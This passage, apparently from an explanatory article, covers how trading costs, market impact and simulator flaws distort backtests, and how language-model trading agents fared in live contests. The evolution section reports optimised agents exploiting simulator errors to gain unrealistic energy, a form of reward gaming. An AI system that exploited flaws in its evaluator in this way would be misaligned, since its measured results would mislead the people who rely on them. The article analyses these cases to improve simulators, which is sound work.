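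(A stock counts twice if it had enough orders both before and after a system upgrade in 2015.) Almost all of the scatter is therefore sampling error. Earlier studies, many based on one firm's trades, found exponents from 0.4 to 0.7. The result favours theories such as latent liquidity, in which the exponent is the same everywhere. Sato and Kanazawa rejected two theories in which the exponent depends on how order sizes vary in each stock.

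The coefficient *c* does differ between stocks, with an average of 0.84. Copying that number into a simulator is risky, because the paper measures volatility as the day's highest price minus its lowest. For a random walk, this range is about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so a simulator that uses the standard deviation needs a coefficient of about 1.3. If it used 0.84, it would understate impact by more than a third. In the earlier example of a forecast worth 10 basis points, the agent would then choose an order about 2.5 times the best size and lose money on average.

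The two datasets also give different answers on whether trading more slowly lowers costs. According to *The "double" square-root law*, which uses the same Tokyo records, impact does not depend on how long the order takes. For the IBM order, a square-root law with a coefficient of 1 gives an average cost of 33 basis points at any speed, which is close to the Citigroup estimate for the fastest schedule but nearly double the estimate for the slowest. An agent would learn to spread its orders out under the Citigroup formula but would have no reason to do so under the square-root law.

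### Published strategies after costs

Finance researchers have published hundreds of anomalies, which are rules for picking shares whose past returns standard models cannot explain, but most of these studies ignore trading costs. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2015) applies trading costs to 23 of the best-known anomalies, using US data from 1963 or 1973 to 2012. Each strategy buys shares in the tenth of companies that score highest on a signal and sells short the tenth that score lowest.

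They estimated each share's half-spread from daily prices with an extension of Roll's model and charged it on every trade. This leaves out market impact, so the costs are those of a small trader who uses market orders. The table shows their average monthly results for each group. Turnover is the share of each side that the strategy replaces in a month.

| Turnover group | Strategies | Average turnover | Return before costs | Cost | Return after costs |
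|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 4% | 0.43% | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| Middle | 9 | 27% | 0.90% | 0.47% | 0.43% |
| High | 6 | 91% | 1.00% | 1.44% | −0.44% |

The group with the highest return before costs has the lowest return after them, as expected from the identity for omitted costs. The best single strategy before costs combined two signals from the previous month's returns. It earned 1.61% a month before costs but only 0.16% after, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A combination of value, momentum and profitability signals earned 1.43% before costs and 0.99% after, so a developer who compared backtests without costs would have picked the worse strategy.

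These strategies tend to choose shares that are expensive to trade, so using a typical spread would not have corrected the ranking. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) estimates that in 2014 the most common spread was 5 basis points, while anomaly strategies that put equal sums in each share typically paid 67.

Novy-Marx and Velikov treated market impact separately by asking how much new money a strategy could absorb before the last trader to act would no longer profit. Their rough formula is

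new money on each side / value of the whole market = share of the market held on each side × monthly return after spreads / (price response × turnover of both sides)

Buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 6.5% (a price response of 6.53). A momentum strategy buys the past year's winners and sells its losers, with each side making up about 5% of the market. It earns 0.68% a month after spreads and has a combined turnover of 69%. In a $20 trillion market, it could absorb about $1.5 billion. More detailed estimates gave about $5 billion for momentum, over $100 billion for strategies based on company size or profitability, and a few hundred million dollars for the few high-turnover strategies that remained profitable after the spread.

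### Machine-learned stock selection

A neural network trained to predict returns is likewise rewarded for favouring shares that are expensive to trade. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested this by removing such shares. The table shows monthly returns before costs, from 1987 to 2017, for a strategy based on a network with three hidden layers. The strategy bought the tenth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short the tenth with the lowest, in equal amounts. The figures come from the paper's *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*.

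| Shares included | Return | Return not explained by six common factors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% |
| Companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% |
| All except the smallest companies | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Rated companies, except around a downgrade | 0.67% | −0.03% |

The last row helps show where the profit came from, but nobody could have used this strategy. It excludes each company from a year before a downgrade to a year after, and investors do not know about downgrades a year ahead.

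Removing the smallest companies cut the network's return by half, to 1.24%, and a simple linear model's by about 60%, from 1.22% to 0.47%, so reliance on these companies is not specific to neural networks. Retraining the network without them raised its return on the remaining shares from 1.24% to 1.51%. The original network had therefore learned some patterns that did not carry over to larger companies.

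Avramov and colleagues found that reasonable trading costs reduced performance further, because the strategies had high turnover and took extreme positions. Novy-Marx and Velikov estimated that trading costs exceed 1% of monthly turnover for a strategy weighted by company size, and are two to three times as high for an equal-weighted one. An equal-weighted strategy that replaced half of its holdings each month would pay at least 1% to 1.5% a month, around half of the network's 2.47%. Some of the profit may well be real, however, since Avramov and colleagues also found the signals profitable in shares that the strategy bought rather than sold short, and in recent years.

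### One manager's much lower costs

*Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) concluded that a large professional trader pays less than a tenth of the trading costs earlier studies had estimated. It used $721 billion of live trades by one fund manager in 19 countries from 1998 to 2011. The average cost was 12 basis points, or 19 when weighted by trade size. *Trading Costs* (2018), by the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion from $1.7 trillion of trades. Swedroe's *Trading Cost Truths* identifies the manager as AQR Capital Management. Two of the three researchers worked there in 2012, and the third was a consultant to it. AQR also invests in many of the anomalies studied, so it benefits from a finding that they remain profitable after trading costs.

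The low figures are nevertheless in line with other records of real orders. Novy-Marx and Velikov report that a later version of the study put the impact of trading 10% of a day's volume at about 40 basis points. The table compares costs in basis points. The cost in its last row is two thirds of the final impact, based on 2% daily volatility and a coefficient of 1.

| Source | Order of about 1% of daily volume | Order of 10% |
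|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 4 | 18 to 43 |
| AQR | 12 | about 40 |
| Square-root law | 13 | 42 |

The dispute is therefore mainly with estimates from public prices and trades, which describe an average trader, and it matters a great deal for fast strategies. The next table shows the estimated monthly net return of six of Novy-Marx and Velikov's anomalies if every dollar traded had cost AQR's average of 12 basis points.

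| Strategy | Turnover | Before costs | After estimated spreads | After 12 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3% | 0.47% | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| Value, momentum and profitability | 27% | 1.43% | 0.99% | 1.30% |
| Momentum | 35% | 1.33% | 0.68% | 1.16% |
| Industry momentum | 90% | 0.93% | −0.29% | 0.49% |
| Short-run reversals | 91% | 0.37% | −1.28% | −0.07% |
| Combined monthly signals | 91% | 1.61% | 0.16% | 1.17% |

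The last column is too optimistic, particularly for the fast strategies. AQR's trading program splits each order into small pieces of random size and posts them as limit orders, at the bid or below when buying and at the ask or above when selling. It can take up to three days to finish. This delay matters little when a forecast holds for months, but a signal based on last month's returns may fade before the orders are filled.

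The orders also averaged only 1.2% of daily volume, and 97% of the money went into large companies. The anomaly portfolios include many smaller companies, and most of their history predates the fall in spreads after 2000. Frazzini and colleagues excluded high-frequency trades, so their average cost does not apply to an agent that trades every few minutes.

A manager's costs might also be low because it buys only shares that are cheap to trade. Frazzini and colleagues tested this on the first trades made after clients put new money into funds that track a benchmark, when the manager has little choice about what to buy. These trades cost the same as the others. Their model also predicted the costs of two index funds run by other companies, according to Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown*. Both checks suggest that the choice of shares does not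 explain the low costs, but the manager still chose how quickly to trade.

### Putting costs into the objective

A strategy designed with costs in mind can recover some of the lost return. Novy-Marx and Velikov tried a simple rule in which a strategy buys a share when it enters the top tenth but sells it only when it falls out of the top fifth, or the top half for the fastest strategies. This rule, a version of the no-trade region, cut costs by 42% on average.

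| Turnover group | Before costs, original → new rule | After costs, original → new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.90% → 0.76% | 0.43% → 0.50% |
| High | 1.00% → 0.74% | −0.44% → −0.13% |

The rule lowers returns before costs but lowers costs by more. Even with it, the average high-turnover strategy loses money. In *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo*, a similar redesign raised the average return after costs from 0.05% to 0.38% a month. Part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the same data they used to measure it.

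Frazzini and colleagues used an optimiser to reduce trading costs while keeping each portfolio close to the original. This raised the size of the largest global fund that could break even from $190 billion to $811 billion for value strategies and from $89 billion to $122 billion for momentum, but only from $13 billion to $17 billion for short-term reversals. A reversal strategy has to trade often to follow its signal, so the optimiser could save little without abandoning the strategy.

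The usual way to build a portfolio with machine learning is to train a model to forecast returns and then choose holdings from the forecasts. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) argue that a model trained this way relies too much on short-lived signals in small companies, and so earns poor returns after costs. They instead trained a model to output portfolio weights directly, with trading costs in the objective. At each level of risk, it earned more after costs than methods that ignored costs in learning. The gain depends on the cost estimate, because the same estimate is used to choose the portfolio and to calculate its returns after costs.

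Goyenko, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Trading Volume Alpha*, apply the idea to forecasts of trading volume, which help predict what a trade will cost. Their portfolio balances those costs against the risk of straying from its target. In a simple version with quadratic penalties for both, the best fraction of the desired trade to make is

*V*/(*V* + *a*)

where *a* is larger when trading is expensive or straying is harmless. If *V* is 20 times *a*, the portfolio should make 95% of the trade, and a forecast twice as high raises this only to 98%. If *V* equals *a*, the same error raises it from 50% to 67%. A model trained on the financial result can concentrate on the second kind of error, whereas a standard measure of forecast accuracy may treat both alike.

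### Orders that traders chose not to send

All of these cost estimates come from orders that traders chose to send, and traders tend to send large orders when the market can absorb them. Suppose good and bad days are equally common, and impact is exactly linear in order size, at 10 basis points for each 1% of daily volume on good days and 30 on bad days. Traders send orders of 1% on any day but orders of 4% only on good days.

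| Order | Average cost in the records | Average cost if sent on any day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of volume | 20 | 20 |
| 4% of volume | 40 | 80 |

In the records, an order four times as large costs twice as much per share, which looks like a square-root law. An agent that learned from this formula and traded regardless of conditions would pay twice what it expected on its large orders. Novy-Marx and Velikov raise this objection to concave impact estimates, including those from AQR's trades, and use linear impact for their own capacity estimates.

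Selection of this kind probably doesn't fully explain the square-root law, because it would have to bend the curve by the same amount for the very different traders and stocks in Sato and Kanazawa's data. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) reduce the problem by studying over 400,000 orders from portfolio transitions, in which an institution moves its money from one set of holdings to another. The size of these orders depends mostly on the old and new portfolios, although someone still decides when and how fast to trade.

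The records contain even less about the extreme orders an agent may try. Almgren and colleagues do not claim accuracy for orders above a few percent of daily volume, and Sato and Kanazawa left out days when the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers took effect. By contrast, the test agent that Coletta and colleagues used to compare simulators accounted for about 70% of the volume while it traded.

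Suppose an agent tries to buy half of IBM's normal daily trading volume in the time it usually takes a tenth of that volume to trade. The Citigroup formula gives a cost of 108 basis points and the square-root law gives 74. A simulator could fill the order at either cost, but the real market might not supply five times as many shares as normally trade in that time.

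## Agents trading live, and what published tests report

Brokers' records show what orders cost, but not how an AI agent behaves once it has to pay. Since late 2025, several groups have published records of language-model agents trading with real money, or on paper (with simulated money) at live prices. An agent that loses money may have made bad decisions or paid too much to carry them out. If every order fills, then

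profit = profit at the mid-prices when the agent decided − slippage − fees − funding

Profit calculated at the mid-price at the time of each decision reflects the agent's decisions, including how much it bought and when it sold. Everything subtracted from that profit is an execution cost. Separating the two requires those mid-prices, the fill prices and the charges. Few records contain all of these, and most come from the company that ran the agents.

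### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena. Its organiser, the startup Nof1, has a commercial interest in the results because it is building a system for retail traders to run AI agents. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how six leading models of the time each received $10,000 in October 2025 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They traded perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let a trader bet on rising or falling prices with leverage (a position larger than the money put up for it). The table shows the closing balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which attributes them to Nof1's founder.

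| Model | Closing balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money in 17 days. Other reports give different figures for some models. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, and Aurpay's *Chinese AI Wins Trading Contest* puts Gemini's at 56.7%.

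Aurpay, a secondary source, also says that Gemini made nearly 240 trades and paid over 13% of its capital in fees, or about $1,300. Fees account for 23% of Gemini's loss if Aurpay's figure for the loss is used, and 29% if ForkLog's is used. The rest came from price moves, slippage and funding, which these reports do not separate. If the fee was 4.5 basis points of each trade, Gemini traded about $2.9 million, or 290 times its starting capital. At that turnover, each extra basis point of slippage would have cost it 2.9% of its starting capital.

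Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in enough detail to measure the slippage. Claude's prompt showed a bitcoin mid-price of $107,982.50, and Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, 4 basis points higher. The difference cost $27, nearly as much as the fee of about $30 at the same assumed rate. That $27 includes the spread and any price change while the model was deciding, and the price change could as easily have gone in Claude's favour. The position was worth about $67,000 in an account of $10,259. If the exit cost as much as the entry, the round trip cost 1.1% of the account. Claude made over $1,800 on the trade before costs because the price rose by almost 3%.

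Trading costs mattered more in the trial runs before the contest. Nof1 says these costs dominated profit and loss because the agents kept taking gains smaller than the fees. It then changed the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions, and introduced leverage. The contest results therefore come from agents whose instructions already discouraged overtrading.

In a later round, eight models traded US technology shares in four two-week contests, each starting every contest with $10,000. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, the models together lost about a third of the money and made a profit in only 6 of 32 cases. Grok 4.20 had the best result and made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. ThinkAdvisor gives no fees or fill prices, so readers cannot tell how much of the loss came from bad decisions and how much from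 execution costs. Trade counts are a poor guide to those costs, since 1,418 small trades can cost less than 158 large ones.

### Thousands of agents in one small market

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DX Research Group, which built and operated both systems they describe. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 users put real ether (a cryptocurrency) into accounts called vaults for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users set preferences such as risk and trade size, but only a language model could choose ordinary trades. Every vault used the same model, Qwen3-235B, to trade the same 12 memecoins (speculative tokens with little or no other use).

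The agents paid a 2.3% fee on each trade, so buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.5%. They traded about $20 million in total and paid roughly $460,000 in fees. Users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, a shortfall of 8%. If ether was worth about $2,000, the fees came to 4.6% of deposits, more than half of the shortfall.

The typical user did much worse than that total suggests. The median vault returned 49% of the money put into it, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. For fees alone to halve a vault's money, the agent would have to trade the whole balance about 30 times. At $2,000 per ether, total trading was about twice total deposits, so fees probably explain a small part of the median loss. But small vaults may have traded more often relative to their size, and the published totals do not show whether they did.

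The remaining losses came from changes in token prices, some of which the agents caused themselves. The tokens traded in Uniswap pools, where a formula sets the price from the amounts of ether and tokens in the pool. In the simplest kind of pool, holding 100 ether, a vault that spends 0.1 ether pays just 0.1% more than the starting price. But if 441 vaults each do this in turn, the price doubles. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults bought the same token within an hour, peaking at 441 purchases a minute. A developer who backtested one vault would find almost no market impact, because the test would not include thousands of copies making the same trade.

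*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that 99.9% of valid orders settled. That figure excludes orders that the system's own checks rejected, and it does not measure how good the prices were. Users could set maximum slippage from 0.1% to 50%, so an order could settle at a very bad price and still count as a success.

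The agents' response to fees depended on where the prompt mentioned them. In tests before launch, the researchers moved the sentence stating the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, and the share of reasoning traces that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. Some agents then became too reluctant to trade, and fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to wait. The researchers reduced this to below 10% by presenting the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%. They judged this change by the agents' behavior, so the result does not show that the extra trading was profitable.

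### Paper accounts at live prices

DX Research Group's second system ran from June to August 2026 and let users create agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Most agents had paper accounts of $10,000. The paper system filled orders at the current market price with no slippage and charged no funding. It also closed out failing leveraged positions about twice as late as the real exchange would.

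From 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after a fee of 5.5 basis points on each trade. Fees account for 32% of the larger loss, and Barton and colleagues conclude that fees do not explain the loss. The $69,000 difference implies about $125 million of trading, so each basis point of slippage that the paper-trading system left out would have added about $12,500 to the loss.

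Much of the agents' loss came from how they managed their positions. They used the same median leverage of 5 in calm and volatile markets, and the 205 positions that were forcibly closed, out of 6,400, caused 74% of the gross losses. Their forecasts were not especially bad. They tended to buy after prices had risen, and those positions returned −6.9 basis points on average over the next four hours, with an interval that includes zero.

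Barton and colleagues estimated that placing a fixed order on every position to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, although the fleet would still have lost money. The improvement could be smaller in a real market, since a stop order may fill well below its trigger price when prices fall quickly. The orders must also reach the exchange, and during one 48-hour period an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

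The fleet also made 5,035 trades with real money, in amounts from $14 to $2,000. Comparing these with similar paper trades could have measured the missing slippage directly, but Barton and colleagues analysed paper and real accounts together.

Neither version of the loss includes the cost of running the models. In a separate test on 416 recorded market situations, Barton and colleagues found no significant difference in decision quality among three models, but one cost $8.25 to run and another cost $203.61. An agent that decides every 15 minutes would cost about $1.90 a day at the lower rate and $47 at the higher one. Over a year, even the lower rate would equal 7% of a $10,000 account.

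Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report on four agents run by their own company, Hygentra, which sells AI trading tools. The record covers 2,627 positions from February to August 2026. Most were simulated at live prices with a fee of 9 basis points per round trip, and 18% involved real orders. The last column of the table adds back the 9 basis points to estimate the return before fees.

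| Agent | Positions | Average return after fees | Estimated return before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1,507 | −0.043% | 0.047% |
| Breakout | 349 | 0.028% | 0.118% |
| Trend following | 593 | 0.062% | 0.152% |
| Reversal | 178 | 0.836% | 0.926% |
| All | 2,627 | 0.050% | 0.140% |

The momentum agent made a small gain before fees and a loss after them, so execution costs caused the entire loss. But the gain may be luck, because it is less than two standard errors from zero even if every trade was independent. Slippage of 2.5 basis points on each purchase and sale would have erased the four agents' combined profit, and Claude's bitcoin purchase in Alpha Arena had more slippage than that.

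A configuration setting also disabled Hygentra's automatic stop-loss and take-profit orders from 13 to 25 August. A backtest that assumes every stop works would miss such failures, even if its prices and fees were right.

### The same weeks in a backtest, on paper and live

Researchers can separate the effects of execution from those of the chosen period by running the same method in a simulator and in the market over the same dates. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, did this on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. They backtested 32 methods, including standard machine learning, reinforcement learning and language models, on 2025 data. They then moved the best of each type to the exchange's paper-trading system and four of those to real money. The backtests charged the same fees as the exchange, 0.10% for ordinary purchases and sales and 0.05% for futures.

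Eight machine-learning methods reached the paper stage, from 4 June to 21 September 2026. Yu and colleagues also backtested them over those dates.

| Test | Period | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 2025 | 36.0% |
| Backtest | June–September 2026 | −17.4% |
| Paper trading | June–September 2026 | −9.8% |

Returns had already turned from gains to losses in the backtest, before execution conditions changed. The periods differ in length, but the fill rule was the same, which suggests that the forecasts did not carry over from one period to the next. Part of the 2025 result was probably luck, since the researchers chose these methods for their high scores that year. Moving to the paper exchange then improved the median return.

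Of the 14 methods in the paper stage, 10 earned more in paper trading than in the backtest, and the average return across all 14 was 4.3 percentage points higher. A cost omitted from the backtest would have made the paper returns lower than the backtest returns. The size of the gap had almost no correlation with a method's delay or with the difference between its intended and actual prices. Small differences in timing probably led some methods to hold different positions, and language models can also give different answers each time.

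The live stage covered four weeks, from 24 August to 21 September.

| Method | Backtest | Paper | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| TRA (neural network) | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Holding bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

None of the four beat holding bitcoin, either live or in the backtest for the same weeks. TRA finished 26 percentage points behind bitcoin with real money and 21 points behind in the backtest. LSTM and XGBoost did slightly better live than in the backtest.

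Paper trading understated slippage. The average gap between intended and actual prices was about 3 basis points in paper trading and 19 with real money, based on the paper's table of live results, which gives the gaps in parts per thousand. The text prints the same numbers as percentages. The measure counts better prices as well as worse ones, so the 19 basis points are not all a cost. Even if they were, TRA would have had to trade its whole portfolio about 24 times in four weeks to explain its 5.5-point gap between backtest and live trading. LSTM had a larger price gap than TRA and still did better live than in the backtest, so price gaps alone do not explain the results.

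### What a short record can measure

A few weeks of trading provide little evidence of skill. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over 17 days is about 4.6, so a worthless strategy could easily appear excellent. Extra trades on the same day add less information than independent trades would, because they depend on the same market moves. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. By that measure, 6,400 positions carry roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

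Chance also affects agents that face the same market. In the backtests of *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 test were only 8.7 points apart. Barton and colleagues found that starting identical agents 15 minutes apart could change a result from a loss of $88 to a gain of $21. A live contest normally gives each model one run, and nobody can repeat the same days.

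Some live tests report profits. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), an agent called InvestorAgent returned 40.8% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1. On BioMarin shares, the same agent gained 3.8% with GPT-4.1 and lost 6.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent can also profit just by holding a rising share. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained 78% of the return in its median run, and that none of its 91 runs showed statistically significant stock-picking skill.

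A live trading record can show an agent's costs much sooner than its skill. The fee on each order is known exactly, and the gap between the decision price and the fill price varies far less than the profit on the position. Live trading also reveals rejected orders, long delays and missing stop orders within days.

But the costs it measures apply only to orders of similar size. Suppose a market has a daily volume of $2 billion and a volatility of 2%. The square-root law with a coefficient of 1 gives an average impact cost of 0.8 basis points for an order the size of Claude's $67,000 purchase. If costs vary as much from order to order as they did in the Citigroup data, an impact that small could not be detected in a short contest. An account 100 times larger, placing an order 100 times larger, would pay about 8 basis points, enough to cancel the profit from many short-term forecasts.

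### What published tests disclose about costs

Most published results for trading agents still come from backtests. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers. Their cost criterion applied to 14 of them, and none met it in full. The other four were two market simulators and two framework proposals. The reviewers chose the papers through exploratory reading to cover the main kinds of language-model trading research from 2022 to 2026, so the sample can show which practices exist but not how common they are.

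To meet the criterion, a paper must give figures for commission and at least one other friction. A paper that reports live results after costs must also document that the results include those costs. Seven papers reported part of this information and seven reported none.

The "partly reported" label covers very different practices. MarketSenseAI deducted 5 basis points per trade, while HedgeAgents reported what its system cost to run. ATLAS received the label just for disclosing that it left out execution frictions. TiMi described live fees, funding and protection against slippage, but did not reconcile costs across its historical, simulated and live results.

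*Agentic Trading* found costs in 47 of 80 studies, partly because it checked only whether a study reported explicit transaction costs. A study that charged a commission but ignored the spread would pass, even though the spread could be the larger cost for an agent that trades often. The 80 studies came from a structured search, so the count is a better guide to the field than Xu and colleagues' sample.

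One of the seven papers with no cost information introduced TradingAgents, a system in which several language models take roles such as analyst and trader. Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction by Ye and co-authors that tested it on five stocks over a year. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. If the portfolio's volatility was 20% and costs did not change it, this drop corresponds to costs of about 4% a year. Xu and colleagues note that the published results are not enough to recalculate the portfolio's Sharpe ratio or account for every component of the costs.

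## The same failure in robots, energy storage and learned world models

Market simulators are hard to prove wrong because nobody can observe how the real market would have responded to a simulated order. With robots, batteries and video games, researchers can often identify what the simulator is missing, and sometimes they can run the same policy in reality within minutes.

### Free energy in artificial evolution

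*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms like Mizuta's. In one, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each small time step. The resulting errors are tiny for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the energy they gained from the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

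A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large this effect can be. Its real energy never changes, but the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (2π × swings per second × length of step)²

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, a simulated weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second. The simulator is accurate enough for ordinary swimming, just as a flat fee can be accurate enough for small orders, but selection for speed favours movements that it simulates inaccurately.

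In another case, a simulator of soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. This push added energy, which the robots used to vibrate across the floor. The researchers fixed the simulator by adding damping, raising the minimum robot size and changing how it set the time step. A longer time step can also make the linear Almgren–Chriss model exploitable.

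These accounts prove that such failures happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which a simulator had a flaw and evolution did not exploit it, or did so without anyone noticing. Lehman and colleagues think the number and variety of cases suggest that surprises are common, but leave measuring their frequency to future work. They advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly. This works well for a robot that vibrates across the floor, but less well for a backtest, where a trade filled at an impossible price looks like any other trade.

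### What robot simulators omit

A robot's policy often sends each joint a target angle, which a controller turns into a torque (a turning force):

torque = *K* × (target angle − current angle) − *D* × joint speed

where *K* and *D* are constants. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) points out that the simulation assumes the motor produces this torque instantly. Real motors respond with a delay and produce less torque at high speed. Their gears also have backlash, a small gap between the teeth that the motor has to cross before the joint reverses direction. Static friction holds a joint still until the torque is large enough to move it.

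*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, also lists simplified contact among the omissions. To limit computation, most simulators only approximate how soft materials deform and how friction varies. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), errors in modelling how the motors respond can dominate a robot's behaviour even if the rest of the model is perfect.

A policy can come to depend on a simulator leaving out one of these effects. Suppose a robot has been leaning by 1 degree, and its policy corrects some fraction of the lean at each step. Correcting the whole lean works best in a simulator without delay. The table shows the lean at successive steps, first without a delay and then when each correction is based on the lean one step earlier.

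| Correction | No delay | One-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| All of the lean | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| Half of the lean | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13 |

With the delay, the full correction makes the robot swing back and forth forever, because the policy keeps correcting a lean that is already gone. The half correction overshoots slightly and settles. A simulator that omits the delay therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

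### Training in many simulators at once

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of the simulator. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, describe how the developer chooses which properties to vary, such as masses, friction and delays, and sets a range for each. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a value for every property and runs the policy in the resulting simulator. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score over the draws.

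The values usually stay fixed within an episode. If the program changed the sizes of stacked cubes at every step, for example, the cubes would overlap or separate. Variation has no effect if it is too small and prevents the policy from learning if it is too large.

In the leaning example, the program could draw a delay of either zero or one step. The full correction would then fail in half the episodes, while the half correction would settle in all of them. Training would favor a policy that is somewhat slower when there is no delay but works in both cases.

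In their 2019 work on simulation optimisation bias, Muratore and colleagues tested this method on two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained one policy in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values, and others in randomised simulators. Even the single simulator included sensor noise, and the ball-balancing model approximated backlash by ignoring very small motor voltages.

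The policy from the single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, it failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. The policies from randomised simulators succeeded in most cases. The researchers suspect that the single simulator had the wrong friction for the ball. All the policies had more trouble with the real pole than with the real ball. The researchers attribute this to effects missing from every version of the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

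Their method assumes that the real machine falls within the range of simulators used in training, which nobody can guarantee. If the delay in the leaning example were three steps, even the half correction would produce growing swings.

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows what can happen when randomised simulators omit an effect altogether. It compares three ways of training a walking robot. Two used domain randomisation, and the third used Actuator Net, a neural network that imitates real motors. The table compares the resulting policies in a second simulator, Webots, and on the real robot.

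| Training | In Webots | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, no static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward but fell when walking forward |
| Randomised, with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but could use stairs | Much better than without static friction |
| Actuator Net | Behaved abnormally and eventually failed | Walked forward unsteadily, could not climb stairs |

A developer who chose by the Webots results would have picked the wrong policy, because the one that did best in Webots fell over in reality, while the one that failed in Webots could walk.

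Domain randomisation is still the usual way to move a policy from a simulator to a robot. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that fast, accurate simulators take a lot of engineering to build, and that some physical effects are hard to model at all. It is also tedious to find randomisation ranges that are wide enough for the real robot but do not make the policy too cautious.

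*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* takes the opposite approach, adding a controller to the real motor so that the motor behaves like the simulated one. Traders have no equivalent because they cannot make an exchange follow a simulator's fill rule.

### Battery wear as a trading cost

An agent that controls a battery can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, but each cycle of charging and discharging wears the battery. According to *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026), a worn battery holds less energy and wastes more of it, and it usually reaches the end of its life at 65% to 80% of its original capacity. A simulator that counts the revenue but not the wear has the same flaw as a backtest that omits commission.

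*Co-Optimizing Distributed Energy Resources in Linear Complexity under Net Energy Metering* (2022) gives a simple formula for the missing cost:

wear cost per unit of energy = replacement price / (2 × number of cycles × usable share of capacity)

The replacement price is per unit of capacity, and the 2 accounts for the charge and discharge in each cycle. Suppose a battery costs $200 per kilowatt-hour, lasts 5,000 cycles and operates between 10% and 90% of full charge. The wear cost is 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in each direction, or 5 cents to store and sell one kilowatt-hour. The table compares two policies on a day with one price gap of 12 cents and two gaps of 3 cents, ignoring energy losses.

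| Policy | Energy stored (kWh) | Simulated profit | Wear | Real profit |
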